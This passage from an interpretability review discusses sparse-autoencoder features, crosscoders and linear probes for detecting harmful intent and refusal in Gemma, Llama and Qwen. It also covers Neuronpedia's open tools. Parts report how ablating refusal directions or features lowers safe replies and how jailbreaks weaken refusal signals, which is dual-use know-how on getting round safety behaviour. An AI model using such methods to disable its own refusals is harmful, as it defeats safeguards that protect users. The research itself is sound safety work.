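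In one of those eight tasks, detecting the phrase "living room", Gemma's feature for the phrase scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones, because it did not activate on the French phrase at all. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", does not show that it misses the French phrase. The team also tried removing features whose labels looked irrelevant to the task. This raised the score on two of three tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052, but the gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the change of prompts. Features that are narrower than their labels therefore explain the losses better than misleading patterns, which were probably not the main problem.

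The apparent successes also depended on the baseline. Earlier work at Anthropic had found that features had a slight advantage when a classifier used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did this on 60 tasks, features beat a linear probe on the last token 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. When they compared features with a probe that could also use the whole text, features won 8.7% of the time. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes this as a repeated pattern, in which promising results disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline.

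The same applies to finding flaws in datasets. A feature for ungrammatical text led the team to many sentences wrongly labelled as correct in a well-known grammar dataset, but logistic regression found such sentences too. In another dataset, both methods showed that AI-written text was more likely than human-written text to end in a full stop. Features still have a practical advantage here, because Neuronpedia already has labels and example passages for each one, while a linear probe gives a single score that someone has to interpret.

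### DeepMind's decision

Smith and colleagues announced along with their results that their team would do less basic research on sparse autoencoders. They considered their own test disheartening but not enough to justify the change. They were persuaded because other groups had also reported poor results on classification, steering and removing knowledge from models, while the few clear successes came mostly from niche tasks. They thought that sparse autoencoders were unlikely to transform the field and speculated that researchers had invested too much in them. The evidence was not fully independent, because two members of the DeepMind team, Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on the study of 113 tasks.

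They still planned to use dictionaries to investigate puzzling behaviour in models, and they encouraged research into why dictionaries fail. They named Matryoshka training as a hopeful sign. In this method, the smaller, nested parts of a dictionary must each produce a usable copy of the model's activations without the rest. Nine months later, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, which uses Matryoshka training to detect more useful concepts, according to the company's overview.

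The decision makes sense for detecting something that researchers can already define and label, because they can train a linear probe directly on the examples, while a dictionary helps only if it happens to contain the right concepts. The test provides less evidence about finding things that nobody thought to look for, such as the question marks in DeepMind's own data.

### How reliable are linear probes?

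Other researchers' linear probes have detected harmful intent much less reliably than a score of 0.999 suggests. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, using Alpaca for the harmless prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on prompts from the datasets they were trained on, but a Llama 3.1 8B probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions classified only 7.5% of HarmBench prompts and 15.2% of AdvBench prompts as harmful.

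To find out what the probes had learned, they had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each prompt but keep its form, so that a request to make a bomb became one to make bread. The probes on Llama 3.1 8B still classified most of these prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o reworded the same innocent requests, the probes' accuracy on them rose from about 21% to at least 96%, so the probes had evidently relied heavily on phrasing. This may be the reverse of DeepMind's question-mark problem. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while HarmBench, AdvBench and most of Alpaca are instructions, so a probe that treated questions as harmful would make similar errors.

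More carefully chosen training data helps probes, but doesn't always give them a clear lead over text classifiers. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, a set that pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones containing the same alarming words. On the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the probe scored 0.908 on kinds of prompt it had not seen, while the best text-only classifier scored 0.728. On a second benchmark, the probe scored 0.669, barely above the text classifier's 0.640. Across four models, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the second benchmark's harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts.

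Tsatsos also found that a probe that ranks prompts well may still be a poor filter, because an operator has to choose a score threshold for blocking prompts. On Llama, a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful XSTest prompts caught only 22% of those in the second benchmark, because the probe generally gave the latter lower scores. AUROC would not reveal this problem, since it measures only the order of the scores within one test set.

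DeepMind's probe had several advantages over these. The team removed formatting differences, trained on thousands of examples that included jailbreaks and look-alikes, and used the activations of a chat model in its normal format. Linear probes can also work in more demanding conditions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that probes resisted a fixed set of jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons roughly as well as specially trained language models did, when set to block only 0.1% of ordinary conversations. A probe's quality seems to depend more on its training examples than one would guess from the 0.999. But neither Wang and colleagues nor Tsatsos tested sparse features, so their results are no evidence that features would have done better.

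### Comparing refusals with internal features

Features might still be useful for checking whether a model's refusal matches its internal activity. *BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026) tried this on biology questions during a weekend hackathon. The idea was that a model might refuse while its features for hazardous content stay active, and that such a refusal might be easier to overcome.

The method first has automatic judges classify the reply as a refusal, an answer, a hedge, a partial answer or an evasion, which gives a list of weights $\mathbf{s}$. It then adds up the model's feature activity in five groups: biology, hazardous content, refusal, hedging and deception. This gives a second list, $\mathbf{f}$. A matrix $T$ converts the type of reply into the feature activity one would expect with it, and the divergence score is

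$$D = 1 - \cos\bigl(\mathbf{f},\ T^{\top}\mathbf{s}\bigr)$$

As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are only two groups, hazard and refusal, and a sound refusal should produce the pattern $(0, 1)$. If the measured activity is $(3, 4)$, its cosine with that pattern is 0.8 and $D$ is 0.2. If the activity is $(4, 3)$, $D$ rises to 0.4 because the hazard features are stronger than the refusal features.

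On Gemma 2 2B with a Gemma Scope dictionary, the average score was 0.47 for harmless biology and 0.67 for questions close to a real hazard, but DeLeeuw had fitted $T$ on the same 75 prompts. With a $T$ fitted on differently worded prompts, harmless biology had the higher average score.

The feature groups are also doubtful. In a larger set of prompts, the "refusal" features were active in nearly all of Gemma's answers to harmless biology questions. DeLeeuw suggests that Gemma's refusal mechanism may detect biology rather than hazard, but a simpler explanation is that these are not refusal features. DeLeeuw chose them by comparing activity on different sets of prompts, without intervening on them, and many represent general technical or administrative vocabulary. The refusal features that Yeo and colleagues tested by intervention were almost inactive on harmless prompts.

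The most striking result came from Gemma 4 E2B, a newer small model, with a dictionary that DeLeeuw trained during the hackathon. The score $D$ averaged 0.25 for refusals and 0.90 for answers, with no overlap. This gap may come entirely from the judges' classification of the replies, because the type of reply is itself an input to the formula. Even if the feature activity were identical for every prompt, $D$ would take one value for refusals and another for answers. Within each group, the scores varied by only 0.001 to 0.004, as expected if the features hardly changed.

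In a separate part of the study, DeLeeuw looked only at what models refuse, comparing prompts about hazardous biology with prompts about psilocybin, the drug in hallucinogenic mushrooms. Psilocybin is illegal under US federal law but has low toxicity. The table shows the percentage of prompts refused.

| Model | Biology close to a hazard | How psilocybin works | Growing the mushrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
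| Gemma 2 2B, replies up to 80 tokens | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Gemma 2 2B, replies up to 150 tokens | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 91 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 95 | 75 | 50 |

Only Gemma refused the drug questions more often than the hazardous ones. Legal status can't fully explain this, because cannabis is in the same federal category and Gemma refused none of the questions about growing it. DeLeeuw suggests that refusal partly depends on cultural taboo and how often a subject appears in training data.

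Each psilocybin figure comes from only three or four prompts, so 25% can mean a single refusal. A further run with 27 prompts about cannabis and psilocybin had results in the same direction. The zeros for hazardous biology are a bigger problem, because Gemma hedged on all 22 prompts instead of answering freely, and the prompts described a category of hazard instead of making ordinary requests. DeLeeuw later used another language model to generate explicit requests, and Gemma refused 67% of the 100 hazardous ones, a higher rate than for psilocybin in any condition. Gemma's apparent tendency to refuse taboo requests more often than hazardous ones may therefore be mostly an effect of wording.

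## Do dictionaries trained on ordinary text capture refusal?

Much of the research on refusal uses dictionaries trained on base models and ordinary documents, although Gemma and Llama learn to refuse later, in chat training. This works only if the base model's features still describe the chat model's activations, and if the dictionary can represent refusal even though its training data contained few refusals. There is fairly good evidence that the dictionaries transfer between models, but it is more doubtful that they represent refusal in a usable way.

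### Base dictionaries on chat models

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Mistral 7B, one on the base model and one on the chat model. Both dictionaries came from a middle layer and from the same ordinary text, a collection called the Pile. The researchers then replaced the chat model's activations with each dictionary's copy and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. They reported this as the share of loss recovered:

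$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{copy}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the untouched model's loss, $L_{\text{copy}}$ is the loss when the copy replaces the activation, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when zeros replace it.

| Text given to the chat model | Dictionary | Active features per token | Loss recovered | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | Chat | 101 | 99.01% | 69.2% |
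| Ordinary text | Base | 126 | 98.85% | 60.9% |
| User prompts | Chat | 95 | 100.9% | 62.6% |
| User prompts | Base | 147 | 99.95% | 52.3% |
| The model's replies | Chat | 168 | 97.67% | 54.4% |
| The model's replies | Base | 190 | 97.42% | 49.7% |

The base dictionary is almost as good as the chat one by loss recovered, but a high score on this measure is easy to get. Replacing the activations with zeros raises the loss on ordinary text from 1.70 to 10.37, so almost any reasonable reconstruction scores above 95%. The gap is clearer in the other two columns, where the base dictionary uses more features and explains less of the variance. The prompts were also everyday instructions from Alpaca, so the test is weak evidence about refusal.

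There were two failures. Base dictionaries could not reconstruct a few unusually large activations, fewer than 1% of the total, most of them at the marker that opens a text or at line breaks. Training the Mistral base dictionary on 5 million more tokens, after the original 800 million, largely fixed this. The problem may matter for the silent features that Prakash and colleagues found in Llama, because nearly all the ones that became active did so at the opening marker. If Llama Scope has the same weakness, its features are least reliable at that marker.

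The other failure was the first-generation Gemma 2B. Its base dictionaries did not transfer to the chat version at all, and the two versions have unusually different weights. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* also found that transfer depends on the model and how its developers fine-tuned it.

### How a good copy can hide refusal

A dictionary can reconstruct an activation well without having a feature for everything in it. Suppose that activations have four entries and the refusal direction is $\mathbf{r} = (0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.5)$. The dictionary has no refusal feature, but it has one feature along each axis, for chemistry, line breaks, formal writing and the end of a reply. Then

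$$\mathbf{r} = 0.5\,\mathbf{v}_1 + 0.5\,\mathbf{v}_2 + 0.5\,\mathbf{v}_3 + 0.5\,\mathbf{v}_4$$

The four features together give a perfect reconstruction, but someone reading their labels would not guess that the model is about to refuse. Each feature has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with the refusal direction. If $k$ perpendicular features share a direction equally, each one's similarity to it is $1/\sqrt{k}$, or about 0.18 for 32 features.

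Training does discourage splitting refusal across four features, because it penalizes four active features more than one. But a single refusal feature would reduce the penalty only on tokens where the model is about to refuse, and ordinary documents have very few of those. Because the number of features is limited, using one for something more common reduces the average error more. A wider dictionary might have room for a refusal feature, or the training text could include more refusals.

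### Training on conversations

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a later study by the same group, tested the effect of the training text. The researchers trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features for the chat version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, each on 400 million tokens. One used the Pile, with each document wrapped in chat markers, and the other used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of a million conversations between users and various chatbots.

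The chat-text dictionary explained 81% of the variance on conversations, and the Pile dictionary explained 75%. The gap was much larger for refusal. The researchers took the features whose average activity differed most between harmful and harmless requests, then fitted a weighted sum of them to the refusal direction. With the Pile dictionary, they needed more than 32 features to get a better fit than a single feature from the chat-text dictionary gave.

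That single feature was active on the chat markers at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. Another was active in the same place, often after sexual requests, and a third was active at the end of harmless requests. The Pile dictionary's closest match to the refusal direction was a feature for references to harm, which tended to activate on or near words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". It resembles a harm feature more than a refusal feature. This makes sense because ordinary text mentions bombs far more often than it includes requests for help building them.

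The researchers also removed each dictionary's best-matching direction from the model's activations on 100 harmful instructions. Removing the chat-text feature weakened refusal more than removing the Pile feature did, and slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself. They read some of the replies to check that the model still worked, but did not measure damage to its other abilities.

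They then separated the effect of the text from the effect of the model by training two more dictionaries on the base version of Qwen. The one trained on conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat-model dictionary trained on the Pile. So for refusal, the training text mattered more than whether the dictionary was trained on the base or chat model. The few chat-model dictionaries in the first Gemma Scope have the weaker combination of a chat model and pretraining text.

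The study covers one very small model, with one dictionary for each condition. Dictionaries vary with their random starting values, so chance could account for some of the difference. The researchers suggested repeating the test on the widest Gemma Scope dictionaries, to see whether a million features would be enough to capture refusal.

### How well does this apply to Gemma 2?

The study began with Krzyzanowski's observation that the refusal direction of Gemma 2 2B was spread over many features in one of the Gemma Scope dictionaries, though the write-up gives no figures.

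Galichin and colleagues trained a dictionary of 65,536 features on the base version of Gemma 2 2B, using ordinary text, and compared its features with the chat model's refusal direction. The feature that differed most between harmful and harmless prompts had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with that direction. A fitted sum of 8 features reached 0.30, and the 64 features in their steering experiment reached 0.51. That is a poor match but well above chance, since 64 random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space would reach about 0.17.

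Galichin and colleagues also ran the same search on the base model's activations, with the same dictionary and prompts. Only 5 of the 64 features matched those found with the chat model. Removing the direction built from the base model's features lowered the share of safe replies to about 70%, while removing the chat model's direction lowered it to about 10%. Adding the base model's direction to harmless prompts caused refusals less than 5% of the time, compared with about half the time for the chat model's direction. They conclude that chat training changes when existing features activate, which they call feature drift, and that this explains much of refusal without any new features.

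The result is encouraging for controlling refusal with a base dictionary, but less so for understanding refusal, because a direction made of 64 features with unrelated origins is hard to interpret.

The appendix to Yeo and colleagues' paper has the only check on Gemma Scope itself. They trained the dictionaries for layers 12 to 16 of Gemma 2 2B further on LMSYS-Chat-1M and compared them with the originals. Replacing the model's activations with the original dictionaries' reconstructions raised the loss on Gemma's replies to everyday instructions by 0.13 to 0.18, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.04 for the tuned dictionaries. Yeo and colleagues call the difference inconsequential because they selected features on prompts, where the two versions had similar losses. But on harmful prompts the share of loss recovered exceeded 100% in several layers, meaning that the model predicted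 the text better with the reconstructions than with its own activations. Chat training doesn't teach a model to predict what users write, so a distorted activation can happen to improve the prediction. Loss on those prompts therefore can't be a good guide to how accurate the reconstructions are.

The tuned dictionaries also reconstructed the refusal direction better, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 compared with 0.86. The paper calls this a slight improvement, which seems to understate the change. At 0.86, about 26% of the reconstructed direction's squared length is perpendicular to the original direction, compared with only about 4% at 0.98.

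Yeo and colleagues take the check as support for using base dictionaries. It shows that most of the refusal direction is preserved, but this isn't enough because, as in the toy example, a cosine of 0.86 for the whole copy doesn't show how many features contribute to it. They did not repeat their search for refusal features with the tuned dictionaries, although they call this a promising next step, and they made no similar check for Llama.

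A base dictionary can sometimes isolate a refusal feature. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* used a dictionary for the base version of Qwen3 1.7B and found a feature that produced the "As" of a stock refusal. But Qwen may be a special case. Galichin and colleagues found that base dictionaries lost very little accuracy on the chat versions of Qwen2.5, while the loss was clearer for Gemma and Llama. They attribute the Qwen result to the large amount of conversation in the training data of Qwen's base models.

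### One dictionary for both models

Comparing a base dictionary with a chat dictionary is awkward because feature 500 in one doesn't correspond to feature 500 in the other. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for both models. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in 2024, and Kissane and colleagues' *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (2024) provided the first open version for Gemma 2 2B.

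The crosscoder runs the same text through both models and takes both activations at each token, $\mathbf{x}^{\text{base}}$ and $\mathbf{x}^{\text{chat}}$. Each feature has a single strength, calculated from the pair:

$$f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathbf{w}_j^{\text{base}}\cdot\mathbf{x}^{\text{base}} + \mathbf{w}_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot\mathbf{x}^{\text{chat}} + b_j\bigr)$$

ReLU turns negative values into zero. The feature also has two directions, one for rebuilding each model's activation:

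$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{v}_j^{\text{base}} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{v}_j^{\text{chat}} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{chat}}$$

The lengths of the two directions are free to differ. If a feature helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, its base direction should shrink to nothing. Researchers therefore sort features by their relative length:

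$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\lVert\mathbf{v}_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert\mathbf{v}_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\bigl(\lVert\mathbf{v}_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\ \lVert\mathbf{v}_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\bigr)} + 1\right)$$

A value of 0.5 means the lengths are equal and the feature is shared. A value near 1 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a value near 0 means it is specific to the base model. In the open replication, most of the 16,384 features were shared, about 225 were specific to the chat model, and about 60 were specific to the base model.

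Chat-only features look like the obvious place to search for refusal. The trouble is that many of them aren't really chat-only.

### False chat-only features

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced the problem to the penalty that the standard method uses to keep the number of active features low:

$$\mu\sum_j f_j\,\bigl(\lVert\mathbf{v}_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert\mathbf{v}_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\bigr)$$

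The penalty increases with a direction's length, so it can push a base direction to zero when a concept is present but weaker in the base model. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

Splitting one shared concept into two features also leaves the penalty unchanged. Suppose a concept has a strength of 2 and a direction of length 1 in both models. One shared feature adds $2 \times (1+1) = 4$ to the penalty, and a chat-only feature plus a base-only feature add the same amount, $2 \times 1 + 2 \times 1 = 4$. If the crosscoder splits the concept, the chat-only feature looks like something chat training added. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only feature whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9, though many of these pairs were active mainly in different contexts.

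To detect false chat-only features, they asked how well each one's chat direction explained the base model too. For a target $\mathbf{y}^m$ taken from model $m$, they found the multiplier $\beta_j^m$ that fits best over many tokens $i$, and compared the two models:

$$\beta_j^m = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \bigl\lVert \beta\, f_j(i)\,\mathbf{v}_j^{\text{chat}} - \mathbf{y}_i^m \bigr\rVert^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

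A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. The test for shrinkage uses the part of the activation that the other features don't explain as its target, while the test for splitting uses the crosscoder's reconstruction.

The correction drops the penalty on length and uses BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest feature activations in each batch of text. A concept split into two features now takes up two of those limited places, while a shared feature takes up one. With 73,728 features for the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the standard crosscoder labelled 3,176 as chat-only and the corrected one labelled 134. Most of the 3,176 failed the tests, while most of the 134 passed.

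The corrected version does more than apply a stricter standard. Minder and colleagues compared the 3,176 features with an equal number of its most chat-leaning features, and more of the corrected version's features passed at every threshold. They found the same problem in the open replication and in crosscoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B.

### Do these features produce chat behaviour?

For a causal test, Minder and colleagues ran the base model up to the middle layer, added the chat contributions of a set $S$ of features, and let the chat model finish:

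$$\mathbf{x}_S = \mathbf{x}^{\text{base}} + \sum_{j\in S} f_j\,\mathbf{v}_j^{\text{chat}}$$

They used KL divergence to measure how far the resulting next-token probabilities were from the real chat model's on 512 conversations. Over the first nine reply tokens they scored, the more chat-specific half of the corrected crosscoder's 3,176 features closed 50% of the gap, while the other half closed 6%. In the standard crosscoder, the half with the highest $\Delta_j$ did slightly worse than the half with the lowest, so the length comparison did not help find the features that mattered.

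Substituting all the features closed 78% of the gap over those early tokens but 59% over whole replies. Over whole replies, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct was at least as important as the features. This limitation matters less for refusal than for most behaviour, because a refusal usually starts at the beginning of the reply.

About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on chat-template tokens. Using the chat model's real activations on those tokens alone did at least as well as adding the best half of the features. This fits Yeo and colleagues' finding that refusal features are strongest on the template tokens. Ordinary text has no such tokens, which may be another reason it is a poor source of refusal features. Even the open replication used plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, because Gemma's official template often broke the base model.

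### Refusal features with different triggers

Several of the corrected crosscoder's chat-only features concern refusal. Minder and colleagues read the passages that activated these features, guessed what each feature represented and wrote prompts to test the guess. The table gives the highest strength of four features on four prompts.

| Feature and description | How to build a bomb | Why men are "so evil" | Dislike of French people | Whether sex should hurt |
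|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70149, requests for harmful instructions | 75.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 24613, harmful content | 77.2 | 14.5 | 20.1 | 0 |
| 20384, stereotypes about race or gender | 0 | 53.5 | 47.9 | 0 |
| 7736, sensitive topics in general | 64.9 | 55.5 | 43.6 | 42.2 |

A fifth feature, 38009, became active only after the model had refused. It probably results from a refusal rather than causing one, though it could help the model continue refusing.

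These features are easier to interpret than the base dictionaries' refusal features, which have labels about advertising and produce. They also divide refusal differently. Feature 20384 does not activate on the bomb question, so it might not have met Yeo and colleagues' definition of a refusal feature. But it is nearly absent from the base model, so it doesn't simply detect a subject that base models already represent.

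To test whether the features cause refusal, Minder and colleagues added two of them to the prompt "How do I make cheese?" With feature 70149 at its highest observed strength, Gemma said that it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home, and that cheesemaking requires specific knowledge and safety precautions. With feature 20384, it warned about harmful stereotypes. In both cases, it then discussed making cheese anyway.

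The different grounds for refusing are suggestive, but the evidence is thin because it comes from one harmless prompt, and feature 20384 had to be set to five times its highest observed strength. As with the hugging prompt, a feature added to the prompt could affect the wording of a refusal without normally causing refusals. Minder and colleagues did not report ablating the features on harmful requests to see whether refusals fell. The KL test provides much stronger evidence, but about chat behaviour in general.

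The crosscoder was trained on equal amounts of web text and LMSYS conversations, so the conversations, more than the joint training, may be why these features are so readable. Training an ordinary dictionary on the same mixture would show which matters more.

Minder and colleagues' chat-only features may be compatible with Galichin and colleagues' claim that chat training reuses old features. As Minder and colleagues acknowledge, a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that now activates in new places. The chat model could build its refusal signal from directions that the base model already had but rarely combined. A dictionary trained on conversations would then have a single feature for the combination, while one trained on ordinary text would have separate features for its parts.

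### Gemma Scope 2's chat dictionaries

McDougall and colleagues cite the earlier transfer results as a reason for building Gemma Scope 2's chat dictionaries from the base ones instead of training them from scratch. They also used Gemma's own replies, which fits the Qwen study's suggestion that replies from the model being analyzed might work better than the mixture of replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

Google DeepMind presents the chat dictionaries as tools for studying jailbreaks and refusal mechanisms, among other things, but no published study appears to show that they capture refusal better than the base versions do. In their main evaluations, McDougall and colleagues measure sparsity, reconstruction and how well labels predict activations, using ordinary text by default.

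Indirect evidence suggests that training on chat text helps dictionaries capture refusal. It produced a large gain on Qwen, improved the approximation of the refusal direction on Gemma 2 2B, and closed about half the gap to a linear probe in DeepMind's own test of harmful intent. But the gain on Qwen came from a dictionary trained on conversations from the start. A dictionary that starts with base features may keep most of them and adjust their directions slightly, which could improve the approximation without producing a dedicated refusal feature.

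Llama has no equivalent release. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of how models process negation, used a Gemma Scope 2 chat dictionary for Gemma 3 4B but had to use base dictionaries for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Steering with features from the base dictionaries still changed the outputs, so these dictionaries remain useful for some purposes. But negation is much more common in ordinary text than refusals of harmful requests, so this result may not extend to refusal.

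A direct test on Gemma 3 would take fairly little work. Researchers could apply the base and chat versions of the same dictionary to the chat model, count how many features from each it takes to reconstruct the refusal direction, and ablate those features on harmful requests not used to select them. Gemma Scope 2 includes repeat training runs with different random seeds for one configuration at the four selected depths, so researchers could check whether any advantage of one version over the other is larger than the variation between runs.

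## Who can now search for these features, and what has that changed?

Anyone can download what that test requires on Gemma 3 for free, without asking Google. In May 2024, outsiders could not run a comparable test on the best-known safety features, because those were in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three dictionaries on that model's middle layer, the largest with about 34 million features. They reported features for deception, power-seeking, sycophancy, security flaws in code, and dangerous content such as making biological weapons.

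Readers could click on a feature and see passages that activated it, but they couldn't run their own prompts through the dictionary, or ablate a feature and see how Claude's answers changed. Anthropic kept the model private "for both safety and competitive reasons" and did not disclose its size. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into the features, since a model can represent the concept of lying without lying. Only Anthropic could run the experiments needed to distinguish the two.

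According to Lieberum and colleagues, the public dictionaries available at the time covered smaller and older models, or only some of a model's layers. Several were for GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M, which had no refusals to study because they are base models without refusal training.

### What the dictionaries cost, and what a user needs

Training Gemma Scope took more than 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3. GPT-3 took roughly $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, so Gemma Scope took at least $6 \times 10^{22}$. One A100, a common data-centre graphics card, would need about 16 years for that at 40% of its top speed. The stored activations filled about 20 pebibytes, or 22 million gigabytes. Lieberum et al. hoped that training the dictionaries once and releasing them would save other researchers from having to train their own. He et al. give a similar reason for releasing Llama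 Scope.

Using a dictionary takes far fewer resources than training one. The narrowest one for a single layer of Gemma 2 2B contains about 75 million numbers and takes up 300 megabytes. The Gemma Scope licence lets anyone reuse and adapt the dictionaries if they give credit, but Gemma itself has a separate licence.

A browser is enough for simple checks. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* advertises free tools with "no setup and no GPU", including one for steering a model with features. People who can code a little can start from the tutorial notebook that Google DeepMind released with Gemma Scope 2. It runs on Colab, a Google service that provides a remote computer through a web page.

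Larger experiments need a graphics card. Prakash and colleagues used an 80-gigabyte A100, while DeLeeuw measured Gemma 2 2B's features on a laptop card with 4 gigabytes of memory. For bigger models, *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes a free tool that finds the smallest single card that can run a given model, with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model as the example.

Computing power still limits some results. Prakash et al. stopped adding features to their Gemma search at 2,000 because they lacked the computing power to continue, even though larger sets were still making the model comply. The size of their final Gemma set therefore partly reflects that limit.

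AI models have also reduced the labour and expertise a project needs. DeLeeuw used Claude to run experiments overnight. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) write in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that getting started on research often takes only "a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt". They add that the results are hard to find and poorly organised, so they launched a public catalogue of tools, papers and replications.

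### Who did the research on refusal

Most people who searched these dictionaries for refusal features did not help build them. Yeo and colleagues worked at two universities and a government research agency in Singapore. Assogba and colleagues, who developed the steering defence CC-Delta, came from Apple and ETH Zurich. Trainees carried out the study of the hugging request in two weeks, with Arditi's help. Individuals posted the two studies of feature 14018 on a forum. DeLeeuw, an independent researcher, built his refusal audit over a weekend in April 2026.

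Open dictionaries let more people take part, but some of those people have ties to the large laboratories, and a small network of researchers still connects much of the work. Neel Nanda, one of the leaders of the Gemma Scope project at Google DeepMind, also co-wrote the original refusal direction paper and the studies that tested base dictionaries on chat models. Anthropic helps fund Neuronpedia.

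### How far Neuronpedia reaches

Johnny Lin started Neuronpedia in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. An early version was a game in which visitors wrote explanations of neurons. It collected more than 10,000 explanations, and *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) reports that half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. In March 2025, the site held data on 11 models, with more than 60 million features and other directions. Lin also released the code, so anyone can run a private copy with their own models and dictionaries.

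By October 2026, Neuronpedia listed 40 models and more than five terabytes of data. Its home page still advertises a search over 50 million features and other directions, but that figure is probably out of date. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 64 million features in the Gemma Scope 2 collection alone. Adding the 60 million from 2025 gives more than 120 million, unless Neuronpedia has removed some.

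These figures measure how much the site stores. Neuronpedia's home page doesn't show how many people visit the site or how many studies have relied on it, so its use is harder to judge. The refusal studies provide some evidence, since Yeo et al. and Prakash et al. both took their feature labels from Neuronpedia.

The dictionaries have also become teaching material. ARENA, a programme that trains people for technical work on AI safety, built exercises on the first Gemma Scope. When Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, it said ARENA would switch to the new models. Students can therefore learn the method on the same files researchers use.

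### What openness made possible

The simplest gain is that readers can check a claim about a particular feature with their own prompts, as the commenter on LessWrong did with feature 2213. Nobody outside Anthropic could have done this for a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet.

Researchers can also reuse dictionaries for purposes their makers didn't plan. Assogba and colleagues compared 13 Gemma Scope dictionaries as steering tools. Training the dictionaries from scratch would have been a large project by itself.

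Open models also help outsiders find flaws in methods that a laboratory developed on private ones, as Minder and colleagues did with Anthropic's crosscoders.

Lieberum et al. hoped that dictionaries could eventually help detect hallucinations and explain unexpected behaviour, but Kantamneni and colleagues' disappointing results with Gemma Scope classifiers contributed to Google DeepMind's decision to reduce its research on sparse autoencoders. Some of the DeepMind team worked on that study, so it wasn't a purely outside challenge, but anyone who doubts the results can repeat it with the same dictionaries.

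Even with the dictionaries, outsiders can't trace a refusal feature back to the training that produced it, because Google and Meta published the weights of Gemma and Llama but not the full set of examples used to train them to refuse. Olmo 3 may be a better model for studying this, because its developer, Ai2, also publishes its training data. Neuronpedia now has dictionaries for two sizes of Olmo 3.

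Public features also don't come with reliable explanations. *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* reports that Neuronpedia replaced many of its Gemma Scope labels in November 2025 with ones from a newer method. For Gemma 2 2B, the update covered five layers from 16 to 24. Yeo et al. measured their refusal direction at layer 15 and found the largest share of refusal features in the middle layers, so the update missed many of the labels most relevant to refusal.

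### How many findings have other teams repeated?

Very few findings have been repeated in the strict sense of testing the same features in the same model. More of the general conclusions have support from separate teams that used other methods.

| Finding | Support from a separate team |
|---|---|
| One direction can switch refusal on or off | Yes, directly and on many models |
| Harm and refusal have separate representations | Yes, from raw activations in other models |
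| Successful jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal | Yes, from raw activations, including in Llama 3.1 8B |
| Different kinds of refusal share features | Partly, in Gemma 2 9B |
| Refusal features classify new jailbreaks better than a linear probe | No, and a related test favoured the probe |
| Silent features take over when others are ablated | None published, it seems |
| Restoring features that jailbreaks weaken improves safety | None published, it seems |

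The only direct replications in the table concern the refusal direction, which doesn't require a dictionary. This evidence from raw activations is valuable because it doesn't share the dictionaries' weaknesses, but it can't confirm that the seven refusal features Yeo and colleagues named in Gemma 2 2B are the right ones.

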